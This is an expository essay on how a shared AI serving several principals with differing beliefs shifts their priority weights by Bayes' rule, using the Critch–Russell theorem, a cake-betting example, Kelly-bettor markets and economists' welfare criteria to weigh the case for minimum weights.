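# Keeping every principal's influence over a shared AI from vanishing: minimum weights, fixed-share updates, resets and renegotiation

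## Why would an AI with several principals stop serving one of them?

People and institutions often share an agent. Two business partners hire one manager, a family buys one household robot, and several governments might one day run a single AI system instead of building rival ones. The parties an agent acts for are its principals. They usually want different things, and they also tend to believe different things. For example, one partner may expect a market to grow while the other expects it to shrink. An AI that serves them both needs a rule for whose wishes come first when it cannot satisfy everyone.

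Decision theory offers a simple rule for choosing actions on behalf of several principals. A utility function represents what a principal wants by giving every outcome a number, and probabilities represent his beliefs. Averaging the utilities by the probabilities gives his expected utility. The AI assigns each principal a share of priority, called a weight, with the weights summing to one, and picks the action with the highest weighted sum of expected utilities. At weights of 0.7 and 0.3, it will lower the second principal's expected utility by two units to raise the first's by one, but it won't lower it by three. Doubling all the numbers in one principal's utility function has the same effect as doubling his weight relative to the others, so weights have a meaning only once the principals have agreed on scales for their utilities.

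Principals who disagree about facts would all agree at the start to let these weights change, with each observation moving weight towards whoever gave it the higher probability. If one principal's forecasts are persistently worse, his weight shrinks towards zero, which is called weight collapse. Past some point, the AI stops doing anything for him that would leave the others worse off. This can happen without any malfunction or bad faith, because it follows from the policy he agreed to.

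The AI researcher Andrew Critch worked out the theory in 2017, first alone and then with the computer scientist Stuart Russell, both at the University of California, Berkeley. Their standard for an acceptable policy is ex ante Pareto optimality. A policy meets it if no other policy would be better for one principal without being worse for another, where each principal judges by his own beliefs before the AI has started. Critch's reason for wanting this is practical. As he explained in an interview with Filan (2020), a plan that leaves free improvements on the table may fall below what one party could get by walking away, and the deal then fails for nothing. (In the same interview he said that he does not take the result as normative.)

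Pareto optimality alone is a weak standard. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, gives the example of a policy that maximises the first player's utility and ignores the second player entirely, which is still Pareto optimal. The principals have to bargain over the starting weights because Pareto optimality leaves them open, but it does determine how the weights must change afterwards.

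### Shared beliefs and fixed weights

John Harsanyi proved the classical result for principals who agree about the facts in 1955. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) summarises it as showing that if every individual and the social planner maximise expected utility, and the planner respects the Pareto principle, then the planner's evaluation is utilitarian. The planner therefore ranks options by a weighted sum of everyone's utilities, with weights that stay the same whatever happens.

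Harsanyi's theorem is attractive because it turns a vague question about fairness between principals into a choice of a few numbers. But it assumes that the principals agree about probabilities. Critch told Filan that people often leave this assumption unstated and treat "fact" as something everybody has access to.

### Betting on the colour of a cake

Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, use a small example to show what goes wrong. Alice and Bob own a robot that will soon see a cake and divide it. Each of them gets 0 units of utility from no cake, 20 from half a cake and 30 from a whole one. Neither cares what colour the cake is. Alice believes there is a 90% chance that it will be red and a 10% chance that it will be green, while Bob believes the reverse. Each knows what the other believes.

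If the robot always splits the cake, both get 20. If it instead gives the whole cake to Alice when the cake is red and to Bob when it is green, Alice expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 0 = 27, and Bob, by his own probabilities, also expects 27. Both prefer this policy to the equal split, though they know one of them will get nothing. In effect, they have made a bet on the cake's color, which the robot settles.

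No fixed weights can reproduce the policy. Suppose the robot gives Alice a constant weight r and Bob 1 − r, and after seeing the cake it picks the action with the highest weighted sum of their utilities. The cake's colour affects neither utility, so it doesn't affect the sum. If r is below 1/3, Bob always gets the whole cake. Between 1/3 and 2/3 the robot always splits it, and above 2/3 Alice always gets it all. At exactly 1/3, splitting the cake ties with giving it all to Bob. Even if the robot breaks this tie by colour, Alice never receives more than half, so she never expects more than 20. The same is true of Bob at 2/3. So for every r, at least one of them expects less than 27.

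### The theorem for differing beliefs

Critch and Russell's general result tells the designer how to repair the sum. Write w₁ and w₂ for the starting weights, and P₁ and P₂ for the probability that each principal gave to everything the AI has observed so far, given the actions it took. A policy is ex ante Pareto optimal exactly when, for some starting weights, it picks at every step an action that maximises

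w₁ × P₁ × (principal 1's expected utility, by his own beliefs) + w₂ × P₂ × (principal 2's expected utility, by his own beliefs).

There are two differences from Harsanyi's formula. First, the AI evaluates each principal's utility function with that principal's own beliefs, updated on what the AI has seen, instead of looking for one set of beliefs for everybody. Second, each principal's effective priority is his starting weight multiplied by the probability he gave to the observations. Rescaled to sum to one, these products are the current weights. The arithmetic is the same as in Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising the probabilities of hypotheses given evidence. When the principals share all their beliefs, P₁ equals P₂ at every step, so the common factor cancels and the weights stay fixed, which makes Harsanyi's formula a special case.

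In their short proof, Critch and Russell model each principal's view as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard description of an agent that acts on a changing world and gets only partial or noisy signals about it. The two models share the AI's possible actions, its possible observations and the number of time steps, but may differ in everything else.

The argument requires that the AI can randomise once, at the outset, between whole policies. The pairs of expected utilities that the principals can reach then form a convex set, a shape without dents. Every point on its outer edge is the farthest point in some direction, which is given by a pair of weights, w₁ and w₂. So a policy is Pareto optimal if and only if, for some such pair, it maximises w₁ times principal 1's expected utility plus w₂ times principal 2's, both calculated at the start.

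The next step is to imagine a hidden coin, flipped before the AI begins, that lands on 1 with probability w₁ and on 2 with probability w₂. If it lands on 1, the world works as principal 1 believes and his utility function counts. If it lands on 2, principal 2's beliefs and utility function apply instead. A policy's expected payoff in this combined problem is the weighted sum from the previous step, so the Pareto-optimal policies are the optimal policies of a single agent facing this problem. The agent never sees the coin, but it learns about it from its observations. By Bayes' rule, its probability for each side is proportional to the starting weight times the probability that side's principal gave to the observations, which gives the factor in the theorem. The coin is only a device for the proof, and no one has to believe that the world might be governed by a fact about whose wishes are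 correct.

The expected utility calculation shows the same thing. Before the AI starts, each principal's expected utility is a sum over everything the AI might observe, with each branch multiplied by the probability that principal gives it. What the AI does with a red cake has no effect on the branch where the cake is green. The best action for red therefore depends only on the red terms, where Alice's utility is multiplied by her 0.9 and Bob's by his 0.1.

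If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake is red, the products are 0.45 for Alice and 0.05 for Bob, which give current weights of 0.9 and 0.1. Giving Alice the whole cake scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, splitting it scores 20, and giving Bob the whole cake scores 3, so the robot gives it to Alice, as the bet requires. If half a cake were worth more than 27 to each of them, the robot would split it, and both would have preferred a guaranteed half to the bet before seeing the cake.

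The bet is an optimal policy for any starting weight for Alice between 2/11 and 9/11, not just for equal weights. After a red cake, Bob still has a weight of 0.1 but gets no cake. An AI can thus stop serving a principal well before his weight reaches zero if it has too few intermediate options. But a principal with a tiny weight may still do well wherever serving him doesn't make the others worse off.

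Maximising the weighted sum does not guarantee Pareto optimality, as *Servant of Many Masters* defines it, when a principal's starting weight is exactly zero. Under that definition, a policy fails if some other policy helps one principal without hurting the other, and an AI that gives a principal zero weight can maximise its objective while passing up chances to do just that. *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) uses a weaker definition, under which a policy fails only if another is strictly better for both, and the equivalence between maximising the sum and Pareto optimality then holds. Its write-up of the proof also avoids a slip in the 2017 versions, which multiply the observation probabilities by the starting weight a second time when defining the combined problem.

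### What the principals must already have agreed on

The theorem covers any number of principals. It assumes that they know the policy and that, when the AI is created, they have common knowledge of one another's beliefs, meaning that each knows what the others believe, knows that they know it, and so on. It also assumes that none of them wants to change their own beliefs after learning what the others believe.

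Robert Aumann proved that people who start from the same prior probabilities and have common knowledge of each other's current ones cannot disagree, so a reader may object that reasonable people cannot be in this position. Critch replied to Filan that both conditions describe real people badly, since people differ in genes and culture and may not even be sure that they mean the same thing by their words. This is a fair reply about common priors. His doubt about common knowledge is harder to reconcile with his own result, which requires common knowledge of the disagreement.

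Critch lists other gaps in the theorem. If Bob has seen evidence that Alice has not, she should want to trade for it, perhaps by giving him some of her weight, but the theorem does not account for such a trade. If the AI has to ask the principals for their beliefs and utilities, they may have reasons to misreport them. The theorem also does not consider what each principal could get by leaving. Critch and Russell add that their model gives the principals no active control once the AI is running, and that the appeal of such a contract depends on their remaining willing to uphold it "after its implicit bets have been settled".

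No extension of the theorem seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026, though there has been related work. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) builds on a 2016 theorem by Danan and colleagues, which shows that a planner who follows the standard Pareto principle cannot give everyone a positive weight unless their predictions partly agree. For the wider class of preferences in the 2025 paper, even a slight difference can leave the planner following only one individual. That planner excludes the others before seeing any evidence. Critch and Russell's AI can include everyone at the start, because it evaluates each principal's utility by that principal's own beliefs, and exclusion happens later as observations accumulate.

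*Dynamic Pareto Optima in Multi-Period Pure-Exchange Economies* (2026) is relevant to another assumption, that efficiency is judged by preferences at time zero. Economists who study how to allocate consumption over time have usually defined it that way, and the paper proposes a standard that also counts how risky an allocation looks at later dates. The paper studies risk sharing in an exchange economy, so it doesn't change the theorem. But Alice and Bob's bet looks good to both of them because they judge it at time zero, and it might not count as efficient under a standard that also included Bob's preferences after the red cake appears.

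### How fast a weight collapses

The cake example involves only one bet, but an AI that runs for years settles another with every observation its principals disagree about, and the results compound.

For example, an AI might serve two principals, Alice and Bob, who start with equal weights. Each day it receives one yes-or-no observation, independent of the other days. Alice always gives "yes" a probability of 0.6, and Bob always gives it 0.4. The true frequency of "yes" is 0.6, so Alice is right and Bob is not far off.

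After a "yes", the odds of Alice's weight to Bob's rise by a factor of 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. After a "no", they fall by the same factor. These factors are likelihood ratios, the probability one principal gave to an observation divided by the probability the other gave it. Since they multiply, it is easier to add their logarithms. The expected change in the log odds per observation is

0.6 × ln(1.5) + 0.4 × ln(1/1.5) = 0.2 × ln(1.5) ≈ 0.081.

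The drift is measured in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. A drift of 0.081 nats per observation adds up to 8.1 nats over 100 observations, which is a factor of e^8.1, or roughly 3,300. The table shows the weights when exactly 60% of observations are "yes".

| Observations | Odds, Alice to Bob | Bob's weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 2.25 to 1 | 0.31 |
| 20 | 5.1 to 1 | 0.16 |
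| 50 | 58 to 1 | 0.017 |
| 100 | about 3,300 to 1 | 0.0003 |

Luck affects the odds a good deal. With 55 "yes" observations out of 100, a common shortfall, they are only 58 to 1, while with 65 they are about 190,000 to 1. But Bob has less than a 2% chance of being ahead after 100 observations, and that chance keeps falling as observations accumulate.

The general formula uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly a forecast fits the true frequencies. For true probabilities q and a forecast p, it is the sum over all outcomes x of

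q(x) × ln(q(x)/p(x)).

The divergence is zero if the forecast is exactly right and positive otherwise. A forecaster's log loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. The divergence is the average extra log loss per observation from forecasting p when the truth is q.

The expected log likelihood ratio between Alice and Bob is the average of ln(p_A/p_B) under the true frequencies. Adding and subtracting ln q inside the average splits it in two:

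expected drift of the log odds = (divergence of Bob's forecast from the truth) − (divergence of Alice's forecast from the truth).

In the running example Alice's divergence is zero and Bob's is 0.081, which gives the figure above. The formula also shows that collapse can occur even if neither of them is right, because a small, constant edge in accuracy is enough, given time. If the true frequency is 0.55, both are wrong but Alice is closer, so the log odds drift her way by about 0.041 nats a day, and after 100 observations she would typically lead by 58 to 1. If the true frequency is exactly 0.5, there is no drift, but the odds still fluctuate, and a lead of around 58 to 1 for either side after 100 observations would not be unusual.

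Bob can avoid losing all his weight if he gives Alice's view some probability of being right. The calculation assumes that he predicts 0.4 every day and never learns. Suppose instead that he starts out 90% sure of his own view and 10% sure of hers, and updates on the evidence. Then the probability he gives to any sequence of observations is at least a tenth of the probability Alice gives it. If they start with equal weights, the odds against him never exceed 10 to 1, so he always keeps at least 1/11 of the total weight. Weight collapse is therefore a problem for principals who keep disagreeing despite the evidence, either because their models of the world do not overlap or because the thing they disagree about keeps changing.

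Bob is willing to sign because he, too, expects to win. He believes the true frequency is 0.4, so he expects the log odds to drift in his favour at the same 0.081 nats a day.

### Weights as money

Critch describes a Pareto-optimal AI as a device for settling bets. The description is exact for bettors who follow the Kelly criterion, which means staking on each bet the fraction of their wealth that maximises the expected logarithm of that wealth. In *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012) proved that when everyone in a market bets this way on a yes-or-no event, the market price equals the average of the bettors' probabilities, weighted by wealth. After each event, a bettor's wealth is multiplied by the probability he gave to the outcome divided by the probability implied by the price, which is Bayes' rule with wealth in place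 of prior probability.

In the running example Alice and Bob each start with half the money, so the price of "yes" is 0.5. The Kelly criterion has Alice stake a fifth of her wealth on "yes" and Bob a fifth of his on "no". If "yes" comes up, she holds 0.6 of the money and he holds 0.4, which are precisely the weights the AI would give them. Bob's ruin as a bettor and his weight collapse as a principal are one process. (Whether traders with worse forecasts disappear from actual markets is a further question, which economists study under the name of market selection.)

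A Kelly bettor chooses his stake because he cares about the logarithm of his wealth. In Critch and Russell's theorem, the weights move as they do because the principals chose a Pareto-optimal policy, meaning that no other policy would make one of them better off without making another worse off, judged across all the branches together. The theorem doesn't require a principal to have logarithmic utility in anything, including his own weight.

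The market results also give each trader's exact wealth after any sequence of events, without assuming anything about the true frequencies. If L is the total log loss of the market price and L_i is that of trader i, then trader i's wealth is their starting wealth times e^(L − L_i). No trader can hold more than all the money, so the market's total log loss can exceed the best trader's by at most ln(1/s), where s is that trader's starting share. For two traders who start with equal wealth, this limit is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats in total, however long the market runs. This accuracy is a major advantage of the Bayesian update, and any scheme for protecting the losing traders has to take it into account.

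### A test on a frozen lake

Desai and colleagues built a small agent of this kind and tested it in FrozenLake, a grid world from the OpenAI Gym collection of test environments, in which an agent moves north, south, east or west towards a goal. They modified it to have two goals. Principal 1 wanted the agent to reach goal 1 and believed that every move succeeds. Principal 2 wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed that the ice is slippery, so that each move has a 0.2 probability of landing the agent on an unintended neighbouring square. The agent computed its policy in advance for the whole range of possible weights, using an approximate method called point-based value iteration. The researchers then placed it in a world that matched one principal's beliefs or the other's.

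Desai and colleagues first put the agent in the world without slips. It set off for goal 2, in the top right corner. Each successful move was mild evidence for principal 1's beliefs, because principal 1 had given it a probability of 1 and principal 2 had given it 0.8. By frame 9 the agent had made eight successful moves in a row, and it turned down towards goal 1. Those moves multiplied the odds in favour of principal 1 by about six (1 divided by 0.8 to the eighth power). They do not state the agent's starting weights, so the weight at which it turned is unknown.

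When the same policy was then run on slippery ice, the agent slipped on its first move. Principal 1 had assigned zero probability to slipping, so his weight immediately fell to exactly zero and the agent headed for goal 2.

This second run shows a harsher form of collapse than Alice and Bob's. Bob's weight shrinks day by day but stays positive, so a long enough series of "no" observations would bring it back. A weight of zero never recovers under Bayes' rule, since zero times anything is zero. A principal who calls something impossible that then happens permanently loses his influence, even if he is right about everything afterwards. Principal 2 could lose influence only gradually, because his model allowed for both slips and clean moves.

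A principal who expects nothing more from the AI may be tempted to end the cooperation, so the experimenters also estimated how much reward the losing principal would expect as the run went on. At each point on the agent's path, they ran 100 simulations from there in that principal's own version of the world and averaged his reward. In the world without slips, principal 2's estimate stayed high until frame 9, then fell sharply as the agent turned away. On the slippery ice, principal 1's estimate collapsed with the first slip.

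This is thin evidence, because it comes from two short runs in a toy world, with an agent that followed the theorem because it was built to. The runs don't show how often real principals would disagree so persistently, or what they would do on seeing their prospects vanish. They are more useful for showing when a principal might notice his loss of weight. Principal 2's weight was falling from the first step, but his estimate of his own future barely reflected this for eight moves, because the agent was still walking towards his goal. A principal who judges by what the AI is doing for him may notice his loss of weight only after it has changed the AI's course.

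### Two jobs for one weight

So far, a weight has meant priority, or how much one principal's utility influences the AI's choices. In the market of Kelly bettors, the same weight also measures how much to trust someone's predictions. The price in that market is a pooled forecast, the weighted average of the traders' probabilities.

In the theorem's combined problem with the hidden coin, the agent's probability for each side determines both what it expects to see next and whose utility it pursues. Desai and colleagues call it a little counterintuitive that the better predictor should gain influence over both. It is common sense to trust Alice's forecasts more because they have been better, but the ex ante bet is needed to justify also giving more weight to how much cake she gets.

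A designer can separate the jobs, which also separates their drawbacks. When the AI pools forecasts, the weights affect its accuracy. Suppose that in the running example it pools them with weights frozen at one half each. Its forecast is then 0.5 every day, and it loses about 0.020 nats per observation compared with Alice. That adds up to 2 nats after 100 observations and 20 after 1,000, whereas the Bayesian pool would never lose more than 0.69.

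Now suppose that the AI lets the pooling weights follow the evidence and freezes only the priorities. Its forecasts are as good as before, since they don't depend on how much each principal's utility counts. But in the cake example, freezing the priorities gives each principal a certain 20 units instead of an expected 27, a loss of 7 by their own estimates beforehand.

Under the theorem, the AI uses Bob's own beliefs when it acts for him, so whatever priority he keeps goes into plans that make sense by his forecasts, even when Alice's have proved far better. If the AI used the pooled forecast instead, he might well get more of what he wants, but as long as he holds to his own view, he would expect to get less.

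## Is losing influence a harm or the fair result of a bet?

Alice and Bob both preferred the cake bet to an equal split. When the cake turns out red, Bob gets nothing, which he knew could happen. Whether he has a complaint depends on how much his earlier consent counts once the AI has stopped serving him.

### The case for letting weights fall

Bob expected, by his own beliefs, 27 units from the bet and 20 from the split, and under the theorem's assumptions nobody misled him. He would have eaten the whole cake if it had been green, so someone in his position who asks for protection only after losing wants the chance to win without the risk of losing.

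The bet may also make sharing possible. Suppose Alice and Bob could each buy their own robot and each expects 23 units from doing so. An equal split, worth 20 to each, is worse than walking away, while the bet, worth an expected 27 to each, is better. Critch and Russell had larger stakes in mind, such as two nations deciding whether to deploy one powerful AI together or build one each. If they build separately, they may end up racing, which leaves each less time to make its system safe. A rule that stops weights from falling removes part of the expected gain that gives the parties a reason to share. How much this matters depends on their alternatives. If Alice and Bob could each get only 15 alone, the equal split would be enough to keep them together.

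Falling weights also reward accuracy, because they move resources from plans built on poor forecasts to plans built on better ones.

### Critch's doubts

Critch is wary of this reasoning. He told Filan that his theorem is partly a negative result and said, "I don't think that's how you should do things". As an example, he used the podcast they were recording with software called Zencastr. Suppose Critch assumes that the company handles data carefully, while Filan knows that it doesn't respect anyone's privacy. Both are happy to record, and later Critch finds out that his privacy has been violated. He has in effect lost a bet, and he cooperated only because of his false belief.

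Critch concludes that cooperation and fairness trade off. It is easier to get everyone to agree to a policy that uses their differing beliefs, but such a policy is unfair to those who came in with misconceptions. He thinks fairness should be an added constraint and says he doesn't know where the right balance lies. When Filan asked how the paper could do harm, Critch imagined someone simply running the formula. People would sign up to something that looks great by their own beliefs, and some of them would end up much worse off.

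The Zencastr example also involves hidden information, however. Filan knows something that Critch doesn't, and the theorem assumes that the principals have already dealt with such gaps. The obvious remedy is disclosure, and Critch hopes that people will design ways for the institutions governing powerful AI systems to share what they know. Disclosure would not help Alice and Bob, who have told each other everything and still disagree.

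Filan objected that we already live with institutions that reward better predictors, such as the stock market, and that most people seem to do better inside them than outside. Critch answered with Occupy Wall Street, the 2011 protest movement against the wealth of the richest 1%. He argued that people who have the resources to predict well gain more resources, which help them predict better still, and that a small minority may end up controlling most resources. Filan replied that a person who knows nothing about individual companies can buy an index fund, which holds the whole market.

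Similarly, a principal could keep his weight constant by always adopting the current weighted average of the other principals' forecasts as his own, because he would then give every observation the same probability as they do on average. But this only protects someone willing to give up his disagreement, and Bob sees no reason to do that because he is confident that he is right.

### Agreement that rests on disagreement

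A more general objection comes from the economist Philippe Mongin, who in 1997 coined the term "spurious unanimity" for agreement that exists only because people's beliefs conflict. *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty* (Pivato and Tchouante, 2022) explains that people may differ in both what they want and what they believe, and these differences can cancel out so that everyone prefers the same option.

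*No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2014) shows why this is troubling by comparing two trades. In the first, two people each have an apple and a banana. One likes apples twice as much as bananas and the other likes bananas twice as much as apples, so they trade a banana for an apple. In the second, Ann and Bill each have a dollar. Ann thinks there is a 2/3 chance that oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year, Bill thinks the chance is 1/3, and they bet their dollars on it.

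The two trades are mathematically identical, with probabilities playing the role in the oil bet that tastes play in the fruit swap. But the swap leaves both people with what they like, and an onlooker has no reason to talk either of them out of it. After the bet, one person has two dollars and the other has none, and they cannot both have been right about the odds when they agreed to it.

As with the oil bet, Alice and Bob each accept the cake bet believing it is a bad deal for the other. Alice expects the bet to give her 7 units more than the split would and Bob 17 fewer, because she thinks he has only a 10% chance of getting a cake worth 30 to him. Bob expects to gain 7 and Alice to lose 17.

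One response is to give unanimous agreement less authority when beliefs differ. Pivato and Tchouante describe a 2004 theorem by Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, which applies the Pareto principle only to choices where everyone agrees on the relevant probabilities. Society should then maximise a weighted sum of utilities, using a weighted average of everyone's beliefs. Pivato and Tchouante object to settling beliefs and welfare weights together, because what to believe is a question about evidence, while how much each person's welfare counts is an ethical question. The same distinction separates the weights an AI uses to pool forecasts from the weights it uses to set priorities.

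### No-betting Pareto dominance

Gilboa and colleagues propose a more modest change to the Pareto principle. One policy no-betting-Pareto dominates another if it passes two tests:

- Everyone whom the change affects prefers the new policy by his own beliefs.
- There is at least one set of probabilities such that, if they all held it, they would all still prefer the new policy.

Nobody has to hold the shared belief in fact. It only has to be possible to justify the deal to everyone at once.

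Their example of a deal that passes is an investment in a start-up. Agnes thinks her company has a 90% chance of success, which would bring in $10 million, but she won't risk $1 million of her own on it. Barry, an investor, thinks the chance is only 30%. He puts up the million in return for half the profit, so he stands to gain $5 million or lose $1 million. The deal doesn't depend on their disagreement, because it is good for Barry at any probability above 1/6 and for Agnes at any probability above zero.

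The cake bet fails the criterion because no shared probability p that the cake is red would make both Alice and Bob prefer the bet to the split. Alice prefers the bet only if 30p is more than 20, so p must be above 2/3. Bob prefers it only if 30(1 − p) is more than 20, so p must be below 1/3. The split doesn't dominate the bet either, because each of them prefers the bet given their own beliefs, so the criterion leaves the two policies unranked.

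Gilboa and colleagues prove that the shared-belief test has an equivalent form that uses no probabilities. For every choice of fixed weights on the people involved, the new policy must give a higher weighted sum of utilities than the old one in at least one outcome. With equal weights, the cake bet fails because its utilities sum to 15 whether the cake is red or green, while those of the split sum to 20. This version would suit the designer of a shared AI because it does not depend on what the principals claim to believe.

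The criterion depends on which outcomes are listed, as Gilboa and colleagues admit. Suppose someone amends the cake bet so that Alice and Bob both receive a fortune if the cake is blue, though neither thinks it will be. If they both believed the cake would be blue, they would both prefer the amended bet to the split, so it passes the criterion. The criterion therefore needs a sensible list of possibilities that everyone accepts beforehand.

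### The belief-neutral criterion

Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong (2014), in *A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs*, go further and allow a planner to reject a bet that everyone wants. They begin with a story about two economists, Joe Stiglitz and Bob Wilson, who bet $100 on the filling of a pillow. Stiglitz was 90% sure that it was natural down, and Wilson was 90% sure that it was artificial. They could only find out by cutting the pillow open, so they agreed that the winner would replace it for $50. Each expected to make $35 (a 90% chance of winning $50 net, less a 10% chance of losing $100), but together they were certain to lose the $50 spent on a new pillow.

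The belief-neutral criterion generalises this calculation. The planner doesn't know which beliefs are correct, so she treats every weighted average of the parties' beliefs as reasonable. She then evaluates everyone's utility under each of these beliefs in turn. One option is belief-neutral superior to another if it gives at least as much total welfare under every reasonable belief and more under at least one.

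Splitting the cake gives Alice and Bob 40 units between them, while the bet gives them 30, whatever the cake's colour. If the planner counts their utilities equally, the split is therefore better whatever she believes about the colour. It stays better unless she gives one of them more than about 71% of the total weight.

Another version needs no such choice. An option is belief-neutral Pareto inefficient if, under every reasonable belief, some alternative would make at least one person better off and nobody worse off. By Alice's beliefs, the bet is worth 27 to her and 3 to Bob. A robot that ignored the colour, gave Alice the whole cake with probability 0.7 and otherwise split it would also give her 27 but would give Bob 6. By Bob's beliefs, the same lottery with the roles reversed improves on the bet, and for every belief in between, some lottery does too. The bet is therefore inefficient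 by this definition, even though Alice and Bob would both choose it over the split.

### The case for restricting trade

Blume, Cogley and colleagues (2018), in *A case for incomplete markets*, apply a similar concern to whole markets. Economists usually favour complete markets, where people can trade on every possible event, because the results are Pareto optimal. Blume and colleagues argue that this defence is less compelling when people trade because their beliefs differ. Their 2015 working paper of the same title proposes a criterion for ranking market structures and describes circumstances in which borrowing limits, transaction costs and other restrictions are desirable.

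Gilboa and colleagues describe the rule in a 2013 draft of the same work. An option's score is the lowest expected utility that any person gets from it under any belief in a given set. If the set runs from Alice's beliefs to Bob's, the split scores 20, since both get half a cake for certain. The bet scores only 3, which is its expected utility for Bob under Alice's beliefs and for Alice under Bob's. By this rule, Alice and Bob are better off if they aren't allowed to bet.

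### Is a floor a cost or a gain?

A borrowing limit prevents a trader from betting away income he doesn't yet have. The nearest equivalent in a shared AI is a floor, or minimum, on each principal's weight. Suppose Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the robot has a floor of 0.4. After a red cake, their weights are 0.6 and 0.4 instead of 0.9 and 0.1. Giving Alice the whole cake now scores 0.6 × 30 = 18, and splitting it scores 20, so the robot splits it. The robot also splits a green cake, so the floor has cancelled the bet.

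| Standard | Bet | Equal split | The floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ex ante Pareto optimality | 27 each, by own beliefs | 20 each | A cost of 7 to each |
| No-betting Pareto dominance | Unranked | Unranked | Neither a cost nor a gain |
| Belief-neutral criterion, counting both equally | 30 in total | 40 in total | A gain of 10 |
| Worst-case rule in the 2013 draft by Blume and colleagues | 3 | 20 | A gain of 17 |

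Cancelling the bet produces a belief-neutral gain because each principal values half a cake at 20, which is more than half the 30 they assign to a whole one. If they valued half a cake at exactly 15, both policies would total 30 under any shared belief, and cancelling the bet would gain nothing by this criterion. The case for a floor is therefore stronger when the principals strongly dislike ending up with nothing.

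Floors can also have effects that the belief-neutral criterion can't rank. Suppose Bob is 90% sure that there is water under his field, and Alice thinks the chance is 10%. A well would be worth 20 units to him if there is water, and digging it costs her 10 whether or not there is. The AI uses Bob's own beliefs when it acts for him, so it values the well at 18 units to him. With a weight of 0.1 for Bob, it doesn't dig. With a floor of 0.4 it does, because 0.4 × 18 is more than 0.6 × 10. The well adds 8 units to their total by Bob's beliefs and subtracts 8 by Alice's. Brunnermeier and colleagues discuss a similar case in which one bettor thinks the pillow is poisonous and that destroying it would be a public service. They advise the planner not to intervene when their criterion identifies neither an efficient option nor an inefficient one.

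The belief-neutral criterion therefore supports something weaker than a general minimum weight. A planner who followed it would evaluate Alice's and Bob's utilities with the same beliefs, whereas adding a minimum weight to Critch and Russell's rule makes the AI keep giving some weight to Bob's beliefs, however inaccurate his predictions have been.

### Whose judgement counts?

Defenders of the original bet can reply that these criteria override the principals' judgement. This objection is weakest against no-betting Pareto dominance, under which the bet is not an improvement on the split, but the split is not an improvement on the bet either. Brunnermeier and colleagues accept that their criterion is paternalistic, but call it collective paternalism because a planner can use it only where people disagree, never to correct one investor's foolish choice.

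Their defence assumes the planner knows that some of the beliefs are distorted, for instance by overconfidence, and this may not be true for a shared AI. They set aside people who disagree because they started from different priors, but differing priors are why Critch and Russell's principals disagree. A designer who wants to use the belief-neutral criterion would have to show that the disagreement comes from faulty reasoning, and disagreement alone doesn't show this.

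Pivato and Tchouante name Duffie and Sprumont among the economists who keep the full Pareto principle. One reason for keeping it is that a person's utility may depend on which state of the world comes about. For example, if Alice enjoyed red cake much more than green, she might take the bet because of her tastes, and we could not tell from her choices alone whether tastes or beliefs were behind it. A drawback of Sprumont's approach is that society's decisions no longer maximise expected utility under any one set of beliefs.

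Gilboa and colleagues answer the appeal to the principals' own judgement by asking who bears the loss. They can imagine someone arguing that individuals should be free to bet on their beliefs, but not that an institution managing other people's money should be. A pension fund could hardly excuse a poor return by saying it had adopted more optimistic beliefs than the market. This seems right, and it matters for an AI whose principals are companies or states. Bob's consent to a bet about his own cake carries a lot of weight, but a government's consent to a policy that may stop serving its citizens 20 years later carries much less, since most of those citizens had no part in the forecast.

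### Does protection block useful risk-sharing?

Restrictions on trade can also stop people from insuring each other. Suppose a farmer who thinks the chance of hail is 30% buys cover from an insurer who thinks it is 5%, at 10 cents per dollar of cover. *Pareto Efficiency with Different Beliefs* (Gayer, Gilboa and colleagues, 2014) proposes a strict criterion under which everyone must gain by every party's beliefs. The contract fails because, by the farmer's beliefs, the insurer loses an average of 20 cents per dollar of cover, yet it is ordinary, useful insurance. It passes the no-betting test, because if both put the chance of hail at 9%, the insurer would make a small profit and a farmer whom hail would ruin would still want the cover.

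Gilboa and Samuelson argue in *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity* that even their no-betting test might be too strict for people who are not Bayesian and who face ambiguity, meaning they can't reduce their uncertainty to a single set of probabilities.

The objection is weaker against a floor than against a ban on trade. An AI with fixed, equal weights already spreads risk among its principals. If hail destroys one principal's harvest, the AI sends him food, without changing any weights, because the food does more good there. Changing the weights in response to forecasts adds a bet to this insurance, and a floor limits only the bet.

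### Error, bad luck and a changed world

The argument for protecting a principal's influence also depends on why he is losing it. He may be wrong, he may be unlucky, or the world may have changed since the AI gathered most of its evidence.

If he is wrong, as Bob was in the example of the daily yes-or-no observations, the case for protecting his weight is weak. His weight falls under terms he accepted, and a floor would make the AI keep spending part of its effort on plans based on his bad forecasts. Spurious unanimity is still a concern, since he would not have signed without his mistake. But that is a reason to guarantee him some of the cake rather than weight in an objective that uses his beliefs.

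Bad luck gives a little more support. Suppose Alice and Bob start with equal weights, and the true frequency of "yes" is 0.4, as Bob predicts, instead of Alice's 0.6. Alice will still be ahead after 20 days about one time in eight. Severe losses from bad luck are rare, however. Each "yes" multiplies the ratio of Alice's weight to Bob's by 1.5, and each "no" multiplies it by 2/3. The expected daily multiplier is 0.4 × 1.5 + 0.6 × 2/3 = 1, so the ratio behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. A gambler who starts with one coin and can't go into debt has at most a 1 in 100 chance of ever holding 100 coins. Likewise, there is at most a 1% chance that Alice's weight ever reaches 100 times Bob's.

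When they do reach 100 to 1, luck is an unlikely explanation, and a principal who is right but unlucky will tend to recover without help. But recovering influence doesn't reverse a large decision already made. One red cake is poor evidence against Bob, who gave it a 10% chance, and he doesn't get the cake back if later observations favour him. Principals who worry about this have reason to limit how much the AI stakes on a few early observations.

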